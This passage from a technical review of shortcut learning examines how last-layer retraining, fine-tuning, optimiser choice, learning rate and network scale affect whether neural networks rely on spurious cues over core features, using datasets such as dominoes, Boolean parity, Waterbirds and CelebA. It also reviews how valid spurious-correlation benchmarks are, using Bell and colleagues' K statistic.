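When the correlation is less than perfect, the control supports the paper's conclusion on all three sets. The difference is probably largest for vehicles, because digit features help little there and accuracy after refitting was still close to the best achievable.

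At λ = 1, only the sevens and nines give evidence that the network learned the complex feature from the dominoes. The error rate there was about 1%, compared with about 8% for transfer, so the network had learned something about the lower digits even though it ignored them in its answers. The clothing result was almost as good, but a network that had never trained on clothing did equally well. For vehicles, the refitted accuracy was low and no better than transfer. *Last Layer Re-Training* argues that networks still represent the complex core factor even under perfect correlation. That is true of the clothing in the sense that a classifier can read it from the features, but this isn't evidence that the network learned it from the dominoes.

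### When refitting recovers only part of the loss

Du tested last-layer retraining on the four-class images described earlier, in which each digit always appeared with the same two classes of photograph. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.1%, about half the gap between the original accuracy and the 87.8% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone.

Most of the remaining errors were between classes that the digit had separated in training. The biased network almost always distinguished vehicles from animals, both before and after refitting. When it got this broader category right, it chose the correct class within it 51% of the time before refitting and 70% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the network trained on photographs. The digit had always been enough to tell a car from a truck in training, so the network learned features that separated the two less well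 without it.

Du suggests that the missing information disappears in the intermediate layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports a compatible pattern, in which earlier blocks typically encode the spurious factor and later blocks lose the core one. If so, a classifier that also used features from earlier layers might recover more of the missing information.

But a poor result after refitting can also come from the refitting method rather than the features. *HSFM* applied two methods to the same frozen ImageNet features to distinguish 196 kinds of car. Ordinary last-layer retraining reached 32.8% accuracy. The paper's own method, which adjusts the training feature vectors so that the classifier does better on difficult validation images, reached 85.1%. Both methods end with a linear classifier on unchanged test features, so the features already contained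 information that ordinary retraining failed to use.

Refitting the last layer can also fall short when the correlation is imperfect. Qiu and colleagues tested this on their harder dominoes and staircase sets, where the two factors are closer in difficulty. The table gives the core correlations.

| Training | Harder dominoes | Harder staircases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on biased data | 0.375 | 0.56 |
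| The same network after balanced refitting | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Standard training on balanced data | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Refitting closed a little over half of the gap on the dominoes and under a third on the staircases. It still did better than the methods that guess the minority group, which all lowered the core correlation on these sets. But those methods had no group labels for retraining, so the comparison favours refitting.

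### What happens to the weights

Qiu and colleagues explain the success of last-layer retraining through the separate core and spurious units they found in Boolean networks. If each factor has its own units, a new final layer can reduce the influence of the spurious factor without damaging the core features. They measured the average last-layer weight on each kind of unit before and after refitting:

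| Last layer | Parity: core units | Parity: spurious units | Staircase: core units | Staircase: spurious units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Balanced refitting reduces both core and spurious weights, so their ratio is more informative than their sizes. In the parity network, core weights were 1.6 times as large as spurious weights before refitting and 57 times as large afterward. The figure of 57 is imprecise, because a spurious weight rounded to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, but the increase is very large even so.

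Refitting on biased data also helped, which may seem surprising because the spurious factor still predicts the label there. The penalty on large weights offers an explanation. Take the idealised network from the previous section, whose score is γ_c · f_c(x) + γ_s · f_s(x). Let p be the probability that it gives the wrong label on a majority example, and q the same probability on a minority example. The loss falls at these rates as each weight increases:

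core weight: λp + (1 − λ)q

spurious weight: λp − (1 − λ)q

Increasing the spurious weight always reduces the loss less than increasing the core weight by the same amount, because it makes predictions on the minority examples worse. A penalty proportional to the size of the weights treats both equally. Fitting stops increasing the core weight when a further increase would add as much penalty as it removes loss. At that point, any spurious weight would add more penalty than it removes loss, so its best value is exactly zero, even at λ = 0.9. The real parity network kept a spurious weight of 0.16, perhaps because its core features were imperfect or differed in scale from the spurious ones.

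### Early training and the first balanced examples

Refitting helped most early in training, according to Qiu and colleagues. The idealised network shows why. It classifies a minority example correctly only if γ_c is larger than γ_s. Suppose the spurious weight always takes its best value for the current core weight. The core weight then overtakes it at:

γ_c = ½ log((3λ − 1)/(1 − λ))

The threshold for the core weight is 1.42 at λ = 0.9 and 2.64 at λ = 0.99. Below it, the network computes the core parity but still gets every minority example wrong. Retraining the final layer can correct all of these errors by removing the spurious weight. Above the threshold, every answer is already right, and retraining changes only the network's confidence.

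Qiu and colleagues also refitted networks on staircase data with different values of λ. The first few balanced examples brought the largest improvement, as their theory predicts. When the network has little confidence in the core factor, the best spurious score is the logarithm of the ratio of majority to minority examples. For a refitting set with 990 majority and 10 minority examples, this score is 4.60. Adding 90 minority examples reduces it to 2.29, but adding another 90 reduces it only to 1.65. Labeling just a few counterexamples may therefore help a good deal, provided the features contain the core factor.

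### Networks pretrained on ImageNet

Networks pretrained on ImageNet often start with useful core features, which makes it hard to see how they learn. When Qiu and colleagues compared three spurious factors on dominoes, pretrained networks were more robust to all three than networks trained from random weights, and were also less affected by increases in λ.

Pretrained networks were still affected by the correlation. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, last-layer retraining raised a pretrained network's worst-group accuracy on dominoes to 90.0%, which is 17.2 points above that paper's own baseline and 11.4 points above the higher baseline reported in *HSFM*.

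On Waterbirds, pretraining determines whether a network can learn the task at all. Qiu and colleagues found that networks with random starting weights failed to learn the core factor. *Last Layer Re-Training* compared three sources of features and reported these worst-group accuracies:

| Source of the features | Waterbirds, before refitting | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before refitting | CelebA, after |
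|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Biased dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | n/a | 88.7% | n/a | 73.1% |

Refitting the last layer on ImageNet features alone reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, and training the features on Waterbirds added only 4.2 points. Without pretraining, the refitted classifier was barely better than guessing, which the paper attributes to the small size of the dataset (4,795 training images). The high accuracy usually reported for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is thus mostly evidence that ImageNet features are good for recognising birds, and little evidence of whether a network can learn a core factor while a spurious one competes with it.

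CelebA gives better evidence of such learning. Features learned from the biased dataset alone gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features, so most of the useful information did not have to come from pretraining. CelebA has about 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets.

Pretraining may also explain why last-layer retraining seems insensitive to how the original network was trained. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. All eight networks began with the same ImageNet features.

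Pretraining can reverse which factor is easier for a network to use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained networks to distinguish dogs from cats when the animals' colour correlated with the label. A network with random starting weights relied more on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. According to the paper, this is because ImageNet already contains dogs and cats. ImageNet also contains cars and trucks, so a network pretrained on it has already been trained on vehicles like those in dominoes images. An experimenter who assumes the digit is easier than the vehicle may therefore be wrong for that network.

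Studies of learning therefore need networks with random starting weights, or at least a baseline that refits the pretrained features before any biased training.

Good pretrained features don't prevent the final layer from learning a shortcut. *HSFM* trained only a linear classifier on frozen features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. On Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracy was 89.4% on average but 68.4% on the worst group. Training on the biased data could not change the frozen features, so it must have introduced the dependence on the background through the final layer alone.

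### Fine-tuning on clean data

Another way to remove a shortcut is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the whole network on data without the correlation. Unlike last-layer retraining, it starts from the existing final layer.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a spurious cue. They built three image sets with deliberately easy cues. The first adds a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a different place for each class. The second adds boxes to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and uses the box's colour for the first digit of the class number and its position for the second. The third is a ten-class dominoes set that joins CIFAR-10 photographs to Fashion-MNIST pictures. They tested each network on four versions of the images: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the original cue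 but a random photograph.

Their explanation concerns the path between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. A straight path mixes them in varying proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

Two networks are *linearly connected* if the loss at each point on the straight line between their weights is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their two losses. For the box cues, Lubana and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with the cue and another without it. They found no such straight path between the two, even after reordering the hidden units to match, although they easily found curved paths of low loss. Earlier work had found that fine-tuned networks usually remain linearly connected to the original network. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning may leave a network relying on the same features.

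The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Lubana and colleagues show that networks without a linear connection must use different features, but this doesn't imply that networks with one use the same features, so the claim about fine-tuning depends on the experiments. They also propose *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, which uses the missing linear connection to steer a network towards different features. In their tests on artificial cues, this method reduced reliance on the cue more than several existing methods did, including last-layer retraining.

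The effect of fine-tuning on "clean" data also depends on whether the cue is removed or only made uninformative. In the idealised network, removing the cue from the images sets f_s(x) to zero, so training leaves γ_s unchanged, and the cue has the same influence as before if it returns. In a real network, the two factors may share weights, so fine-tuning on images without the cue could still weaken its influence. Balanced data keep the cue but make it uninformative, which pushes γ_s towards zero. This push can be weak. With γ_s = 1, it is about 25 times weaker at γ_c = 5 than at γ_c = 1, because the network already classifies the minority examples correctly and with high confidence. Last-layer retraining avoids this problem by discarding the old last-layer weights.

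*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a medical example of a shortcut that persisted after fine-tuning. It identified a component of an image model that attended to text in the corners of chest X-rays instead of the lungs. This happened on 123 images, and 121 of them were still affected after the whole model was fine-tuned. The share of all images affected rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. However, the text still correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so the training did not discourage its use. The result is a reason not to assume that local training data will fix a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on clean data would.

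Retraining more of the network from scratch is risky when balanced data are scarce. *Last Layer Re-Training* reset different numbers of layers and trained them on the balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% for the last layer or the last two layers, 90.7% for the last block and 35.6% for the whole network. Accuracy was so low for the whole network because it lost its pretraining and had a tiny training set, not because it still relied on the spurious cue.

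The order of training can also be reversed. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that when the feature layers were trained on clean data, the final layers were more likely to use the core factor despite a spurious correlation. But these networks made more errors on data in which the cue always agreed with the label, because they relied less on the cue.

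## Effects of scale, optimiser and learning rate

Last-layer retraining does not change a network's features. Those features depend on the number of training examples, the size of the network, the length of training, the optimiser and the learning rate.

### Fixed training sets

Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core parity perfectly when given a steady supply of new strings, even at λ = 0.99. When the training set was fixed, the spurious parity often lowered the core correlation permanently instead of only delaying learning.

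The parity experiments used two training set sizes, varying the degree of the spurious parity with 20,000 strings and λ with 40,000. The strings always had 20 bits, so the core parity was equally hard throughout. The runs with low core correlations mentioned earlier came from the 20,000-string experiments, where the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 strings, a λ above 0.9 significantly reduced final performance. A higher λ also hurt performance with 60,000 staircase strings. These experiments show that the spurious factor raises the amount of data a network needs, but they don't measure how accuracy changes with dataset size at a fixed degree and λ.

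Algebra could find the core parity from a few dozen examples, so the strings contain more than enough information. The problem is probably that a network can memorise a fixed training set. Once it has memorised the minority strings, it classifies every training example correctly, and almost no gradient remains for learning the core parity.

A rough calculation shows how much more data the core parity might need. On the plateau described earlier, the core signal at λ = 0.9 is 0.36 times its normal size. The average squared weight of an example in the gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the variance of the random sampling error is also 0.36 times its normal size. The number of examples needed to detect a signal is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the signal:

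0.36 / 0.36² ≈ 2.8

For any λ, the result is 1/(4λ(1 − λ)), the same factor as the slowdown in learning time. By this estimate, 40,000 strings are equivalent to about 14,400 balanced ones at λ = 0.9 and about 1,600 at λ = 0.99. The estimate leaves out memorisation, which would lower these equivalents further.

### Data, width, time and luck

Studies of plain sparse parity, which has no spurious factor, explain more about how the different resources interact. The lower bound of Edelman and colleagues, given earlier as a condition for failure, can be rearranged as a limit on luck. For at least one parity, the probability that the right answer influences training at all is at most:

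2rT / (τ² C(n, k))

As before, r is the number of weights, T the number of updates and τ the error in the gradients. Reducing the error to τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples, so the limit is proportional to the product of network size, training time and data. An experimenter who is short of one of these may be able to compensate with more of another, or by training repeatedly from new starting weights.

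Their positive result concerns the trade between width and data. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the others. A unit is useful if its s bits happen to include all k relevant ones, which has a probability of about (s/n)^k. With a smaller s, useful units are rarer, but each needs fewer examples to tell the relevant bits from the rest. Up to constants that depend on k, the requirements are:

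width: (n/s)^k

examples: (s/k)^(k−1) · n² log n

For a four-bit parity, making s five times smaller multiplies the required width by 625 and divides the required data by 125. A wide network therefore works like many searches running in parallel.

Edelman and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 hidden units and datasets of 100 to a million strings. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and converged in fewer steps. Width helped with both ordinary and sparse starting weights, although the theorem covers only sparse ones. This is surprising under classical theory, which predicts that larger networks overfit more.

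At some network widths, adding examples made success less likely or training slower, but this effect disappeared in wider networks. Networks also needed many more updates when the dataset was close to the smallest size that worked. Some showed *grokking*, in which a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. Someone who stopped such a run when the training error reached zero would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to learn the parity.

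A narrow network can also succeed with enough data and time. Edelman and colleagues describe an earlier result by Barak and colleagues, from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which the required width depends only on k, not on the string length n, but training takes roughly n^k examples. The network finds the relevant bits by amplifying small initial differences in gradient, which the theory of core and spurious learning also relies on. Its weights can therefore move toward the solution while its accuracy is still at chance.

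### Smooth curves from sudden steps

Networks usually learn a single parity suddenly, whereas the average error of large models tends to fall smoothly as the models grow. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues reconciled these two patterns by training networks on many parity tasks at once.

A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose task number j makes up a share 1/(j(j + 1)) of the data, so the first task accounts for half of all examples, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. A network that has learned the n most common tasks, and guesses on the others, has an error rate of:

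1 / (2(n + 1))

The error is 5% after the network has learned nine tasks and 0.5% after it has learned 99. If every task needs the same number of its own examples, the number of tasks learned grows with the square root of the dataset size, so four times as much data halves the error. The error curve looks smooth even though the network learns each task suddenly.

### What a spurious factor would change

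None of these sparse-parity studies includes a spurious factor, so their scaling results don't show whether a larger model relies less on a shortcut. In the example with many tasks, suppose each task also has an easy cue that agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and the network has learned all the cues. It then uses the cues instead of guessing on the tasks it hasn't learned. After it has learned nine tasks, its average error would be 1% instead of 5%, but its error on minority examples would be 10%, twice what it was without the cues.

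A spurious parity would also change the search within a single task. Suppose a 20-bit string has four spurious bits and ten core bits, and each hidden unit starts with 15 randomly chosen bits. About 28% of units would include all four spurious bits, but only 1.6% would include all ten core bits. A network of 100 units would almost certainly have many units suited to the spurious parity, but 19% of such networks would have none suited to the core parity. A network of 1,000 units would almost always have both kinds.

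Extra width would thus mainly help the core parity, and small networks would depend on luck to learn it. That fits the variation between runs that Qiu and colleagues saw with 100 units, although their starting weights were not sparse. They also suggest that a small network might fail because units that have learned the spurious parity tend to keep it, which may leave too few for the core parity.

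### Larger networks and the worst group

The evidence from parity suggests that larger networks should be better at learning a core factor. However, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), by Sagawa and colleagues, found that larger models had worse worst-group accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues summarise its explanation as a harmful effect on learning dynamics that increases the emphasis on spurious features.

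Memorisation may explain this. In the set of 10,000 cars and trucks at λ = 0.95, a network that uses the digit has to memorise only 500 images to reach zero training error. A network that used neither half of the image as a general rule would have to memorise all 10,000. A small network may be unable to memorise even 500, so it can lower its training error further by learning to distinguish the vehicles. A larger network can reach zero training error by using the digit and memorising the exceptions.

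The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because width makes it easier both to find a core factor and to memorise exceptions. Memorisation doesn't help when every string is new, so extra width should do little harm there, but it may be easier than finding the core factor when the dataset is fixed and has few minority examples. The sparse-parity runs also used fixed datasets, but they had no spurious factor that gets 90% of the labels right, so a network would have to memorise all the labels rather than just the exceptions.

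*The Rich and the Simple* trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, on the same Dominoes images of digits and vehicles. A new last layer recovered the vehicle less accurately from the deeper network with both optimisers and at both correlation strengths. At λ = 0.95, the worst-group accuracy of the refitted classifier fell from 71.0% to 59.3% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and from 84.7% to 82.7% with Adam. This agrees with the 2020 finding, but it compares only two networks that differ in depth, and the paper reports no separate tuning for each.

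The question is still open for networks in general. Barsbey and colleagues also write that overparameterisation often improves generalisation, including under spurious correlations, and that this remains unexplained. The 2026 test of 194 vision-language models mentioned in the first section does not directly answer the question, because it measured an association with training set size rather than model size.

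### Training for longer

*The Rich and the Simple* also measured decoded core correlation on Boolean data at two points in training, first at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached and again at the end. It trained small three-layer networks for 80,000 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 strings, each 50 bits long, with a core staircase of degree eight, a single spurious bit and λ = 0.9.

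| Starting weights | SGD, equal loss | SGD, end | Adam, equal loss | Adam, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Normal, very small | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Normal, small | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Normal, standard | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Longer training improved the core features with Adam but made almost no difference with SGD. More compute on a fixed dataset therefore does not reliably improve the core features.

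### Adam and SGD on dominoes

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a weight with a consistently small gradient can still move quickly. If one weight has a gradient of 0.1 and another a gradient of 0.001, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001. Adam's first step at the same learning rate moves both by 0.01. If the larger gradient belongs to the digit and the smaller one to the vehicle, the network starts learning the vehicle much faster with Adam than with SGD.

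*The Rich and the Simple* tested the two optimisers on dominoes at λ = 0.95 and 0.99. Both networks started from random weights and trained for up to 500 epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from the core-only test and last-layer retraining described earlier.

| Network and λ | Optimiser | Original images | Core-only | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
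| ResNet-18, 0.95 | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, 0.95 | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 0.99 | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, 0.99 | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 0.95 | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-34, 0.95 | Adam | 9.6% | 18.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, 0.99 | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, 0.99 | Adam | 0.1% | 3.3% | 69.1% |

Adam left the networks with better vehicle features but did not stop them from using the shortcut. Its advantage in the last column ranges from 11 to 23 percentage points. Even in Adam's best case, however, the network's own answers were only 14.2% correct on the worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the digit still decided most answers. At λ = 0.99, networks trained with either optimiser scored almost zero on the original images. The paper describes Adam as significantly better on these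 measures in both networks, which is too strong for the scores on the original images.

The vehicles may have contributed nothing to some of the SGD features. Three of the four have worst-group accuracies below the 61.4% that the digits-only transfer control reached, although the networks were different and worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure.

The learning rates also complicate the comparison. The dominoes experiments used an initial rate of 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, with no reported search over alternatives. Barsbey and colleagues' study of learning rates compared ResNet-18 models trained at a small rate of 0.001 and a large rate of 0.1. Their batches were larger, so the values don't correspond exactly, but SGD might have done considerably better on dominoes at a higher rate.

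The Boolean experiments are fairer in this respect, because each optimiser used the best learning rate found in a search. Adam still did better with all four kinds of starting weights, but its lead varied a lot. At equal loss, the gap in decoded core correlation was 0.36 with standard normal weights, the case reported in the main text, and 0.09 with uniform weights. Both optimisers learned the spurious bit early, but Adam then largely lost it, while SGD kept it and slowly learned part of the core staircase.

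A simpler image test gave a similar result. MNIST digits had a small coloured patch, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and the colours were swapped at test time. A two-layer network scored 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that the SGD network had learned a simpler rule.

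### How far the theory of Adam goes

The proof in *The Rich and the Simple* uses points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one high and one low. A straight line based only on horizontal position separates most points, but the best boundary bends because vertical position helps classify points near the middle.

The paper proves that, under gradient descent, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the horizontal position, which gives a straight boundary. With Adam, some units also respond to the vertical position, and the boundary bends. As in the numerical example above, this happens because the vertical gradient is smaller but not zero, and Adam without momentum uses only its sign.

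The theorem assumes unlimited data, a linear loss, fixed output weights and no momentum. A separate result includes momentum, but only for clusters that have shrunk to single points, where the optimisers differ less. Simulations with finite datasets and the usual loss showed the same bent boundary, though Adam improved accuracy by well under one percentage point.

A more important limitation is that this dataset has no spurious factor. Both coordinates are valid predictors of the class, and the best classifier uses both. The theorem therefore explains why Adam might learn an additional, harder feature, but not why a network would stop using an easy, misleading one. The dominoes results suggest that a network can learn the harder feature and still rely on the easy one.

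Adam's lead was also small on the photographic benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. With pretrained networks, Adam improved worst-group accuracy by 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points respectively, less than the variation between runs.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate on their parity data, with λ = 0.9. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 200 units, each at a constant learning rate until it classified every training example correctly. Networks trained at higher rates were more accurate on balanced test data and relied more on the core bits.

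The same pattern appeared on ten-class dominoes and several other image sets, with both small convolutional networks and ResNets. One of these sets, Double MNIST, puts two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit defines the label, and the right one is brighter. Since both are digits, the spurious right digit is easier to learn mainly because it is more visible, not because it needs a simpler rule. Large learning rates therefore seem to help with differences in availability as well as simplicity.

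Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate only until training diverged or accuracy collapsed, so the finding doesn't mean that a higher rate is always better. Their main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. On ResNet-18, they compared the learning rate with six other settings, including batch size, momentum and penalties on large weights. A high learning rate matched or beat the alternatives at combining robustness, core feature use and accuracy after pruning.

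Their explanation starts when the network predicts according to the spurious factor. Large updates make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the minority examples it gets wrong, and these then dominate the loss. They prove that if such a network's scores are multiplied by k, the ratio of minority to majority loss grows roughly like k·e^(αk), where α is a positive constant.

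In a batch of 100 examples at λ = 0.9, the majority and the minority balance on the plateau, where the spurious score is 2.2 and each has a combined weight of 9 in the gradient. If large updates raise the score to 10, the majority's weight falls to about 0.004 while the minority's rises to about 10, so the gradient pushes strongly against the spurious factor.

However, the direct push towards the core factor doesn't increase, because it depends on the sum of the two weights, which falls from 18 to 10. The benefit must come later, when the network's reliance on the spurious factor drops. All the examples then regain influence, and the sum can rise towards 50, its value in an untrained network. This fits Barsbey and colleagues' suggestion that large updates repeatedly reset the parts of the network that compute the spurious factor. With a small learning rate, the network can stay near the plateau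 and memorise the minority examples instead.

The main evidence for this mechanism is a correlation across datasets between the maximum share of minority loss that ResNet-18 models reached during training and their balanced accuracy. The learning rate could raise both separately. A stronger test would limit the size of the scores while keeping the learning rate high, and check whether the benefit disappeared. Barsbey and colleagues describe their account as far from a complete explanation.

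The finding also bears on the earlier results about learning over time. Qiu and colleagues used SGD with a default learning rate of 0.0001 for their Boolean data. That choice may partly explain why the core parity takes so long to appear and why the spurious one persists afterwards.

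## What results on generated data say about natural data

In most experiments so far, the experimenter chose the cue, its frequency and its difficulty. Saying that such a result "carries over" to ordinary photographs or text can mean three things. The weakest claim is that a failure can happen, for example that a network can base its answer on a digit and not use a vehicle it could have recognised. A stronger claim is about why the failure happens, for example because the digit is easier to learn. The strongest is that the failure is common in natural data or greatly reduces accuracy there.

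Generated data can prove the first claim for the networks tested, because one example is enough. They can also support the second, since an experimenter can change the difficulty or λ and keep everything else fixed, but this establishes the cause only within the generated data. They can't support the third, because the experimenter decides how often the cue agrees with the label. The Colored MNIST results ranged from a moderate drop in performance to complete failure as the agreement rate rose, but they don't indicate how strong the correlations are in a hospital's X-rays.

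The natural errors collected in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* are good evidence that shortcut failures occur and that the proposed cues cause them. But because the project started from errors, its cases don't show how often models make them.

### Similar learning curves

Qiu and colleagues argue, largely from learning curves, that Boolean data can stand in for images. They plotted the core and spurious correlations, both ordinary and decoded, for parity, staircase functions, dominoes and Waterbirds, and concluded that the datasets share characteristic dynamics.

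Arithmetic accounts for part of this similarity. As explained earlier, once a network gets nearly all majority examples right, its spurious correlation must fall as its core correlation rises. Any network that learns to classify the majority first and the minority later will show this pattern. It could learn in that order because the spurious factor is simpler, more visible or closer to what it learned in pretraining.

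Learning curves on real data can also be compared with two patterns from generated data. Networks learn the parities in separate stages but learn the two staircases together. Qiu and colleagues group dominoes and Waterbirds with parity when they discuss correction methods, but elsewhere they call staircases more representative of real data. Many real learning curves would look somewhat like one pattern or the other, so a resemblance is a weak test.

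The Waterbirds curve probably also has a different origin. Networks with random starting weights fail to learn the birds, so a rising core correlation there depends on pretrained features, whereas the parity networks learned their ten bits without pretraining. The time axes differ too, since an epoch in Qiu's default settings is 10,000 strings for Boolean data and 500 images for Waterbirds. The curves are compatible with a shared mechanism but are weak evidence for one.

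### Predictions tested on photographs

It is more informative to take a prediction from generated data and test it on photographs. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) did this for optimisers. Adam had a large lead over SGD on dominoes, but on Waterbirds and CelebA its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The size of the effect on dominoes therefore did not predict its size on photographs.

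The best direct test of the cause comes from Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They measure how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of a task by training the same network twice. One copy gets standard training, and the other gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. The difficulty statistic is:

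K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | standard model)]

Each P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group. A high K means the reweighted model assigns these labels a much higher probability, so the correlation caused much of the poor performance on this group. K is near zero when reweighting made little difference. Unlike a simple measure of association between label and cue, K also depends on how easily the network can learn each one.

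To check the statistic K, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. On Waterbirds, noise in the background lowered K when a correlation was present, and noise over the birds raised it. These effects are expected from the Boolean experiments, in which a stronger correlation did more harm, as did a spurious factor that was easier than the core one. Because each test changed one property of the images, the results are much stronger evidence for the proposed cause than similar curves are. However, the tests of difficulty used only Waterbirds, whose images are cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds. On CelebA, which contains ordinary photographs, the researchers changed only the strength of the correlation.

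Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe, with region as the spurious factor. Region is a natural example of a cue that is too hard to use. A linear classifier on pretrained features separated animals from plants well but did no better than chance at telling the regions apart, and K was only 0.22. A correlation in a dataset's records therefore does not necessarily become a shortcut.

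### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 correction methods and found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often rank the methods in substantially different orders, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

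The rankings were unreliable even though scores weren't bunched near the maximum. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and the methods differed by similar amounts on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of standard training.** A model with standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
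- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks whose K is similar, and less with those whose K is further away.

They measure the first two as standard deviations, across groups and across methods. For the third, they plot each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K and negate the slope so that higher values are better.

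| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
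| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether models depend on backgrounds, fails all three criteria. The animals and plants data and the text dataset MultiNLI fail only the third. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds that was made to check the method, has the same K as Waterbirds.

The cutoffs are partly a matter of judgement. MetaShift passes the test of discriminative power with a spread of 2.95 points, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. Each slope also depends on just a few other benchmarks, so one unusual dataset could change it considerably.

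A low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a spurious correlation is responsible. Worst-group accuracies on NICO++ are very low, but its K is −0.47, which means that reweighting made the fit to the worst group worse. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, also had a low K. Earlier work had found that image models do worse on such photographs when they come from outside Western regions, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right remedy.

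They also tested whether K can help someone choose a method for a new dataset. The usual approach is to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was GroupDRO. It concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks selected resampling instead, which did better on six of nine datasets. Using the best method from the benchmark whose K was closest to the new dataset's gave the highest accuracy on five of eight datasets, counting one tie.

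Those counts make the third option look better than it was. Across the eight datasets, its accuracy averaged about 0.35 points higher than GroupDRO's but about 0.5 points lower than resampling's. Most of the shortfall came from MetaShift, where the method it selected scored 72.3% and resampling scored 80.0%.

Methods can rank differently even on the same benchmark. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining was best in the published results, but in Bell's own runs LISA, a method that mixes pairs of training examples, scored highest. It reached 87.0%, only slightly above simple reweighting at 86.7%. The exact order of methods on one dataset is poor evidence for their order on another. This also applies to dominoes, where different papers use the same name for quite different tasks.

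### Several cues in one image

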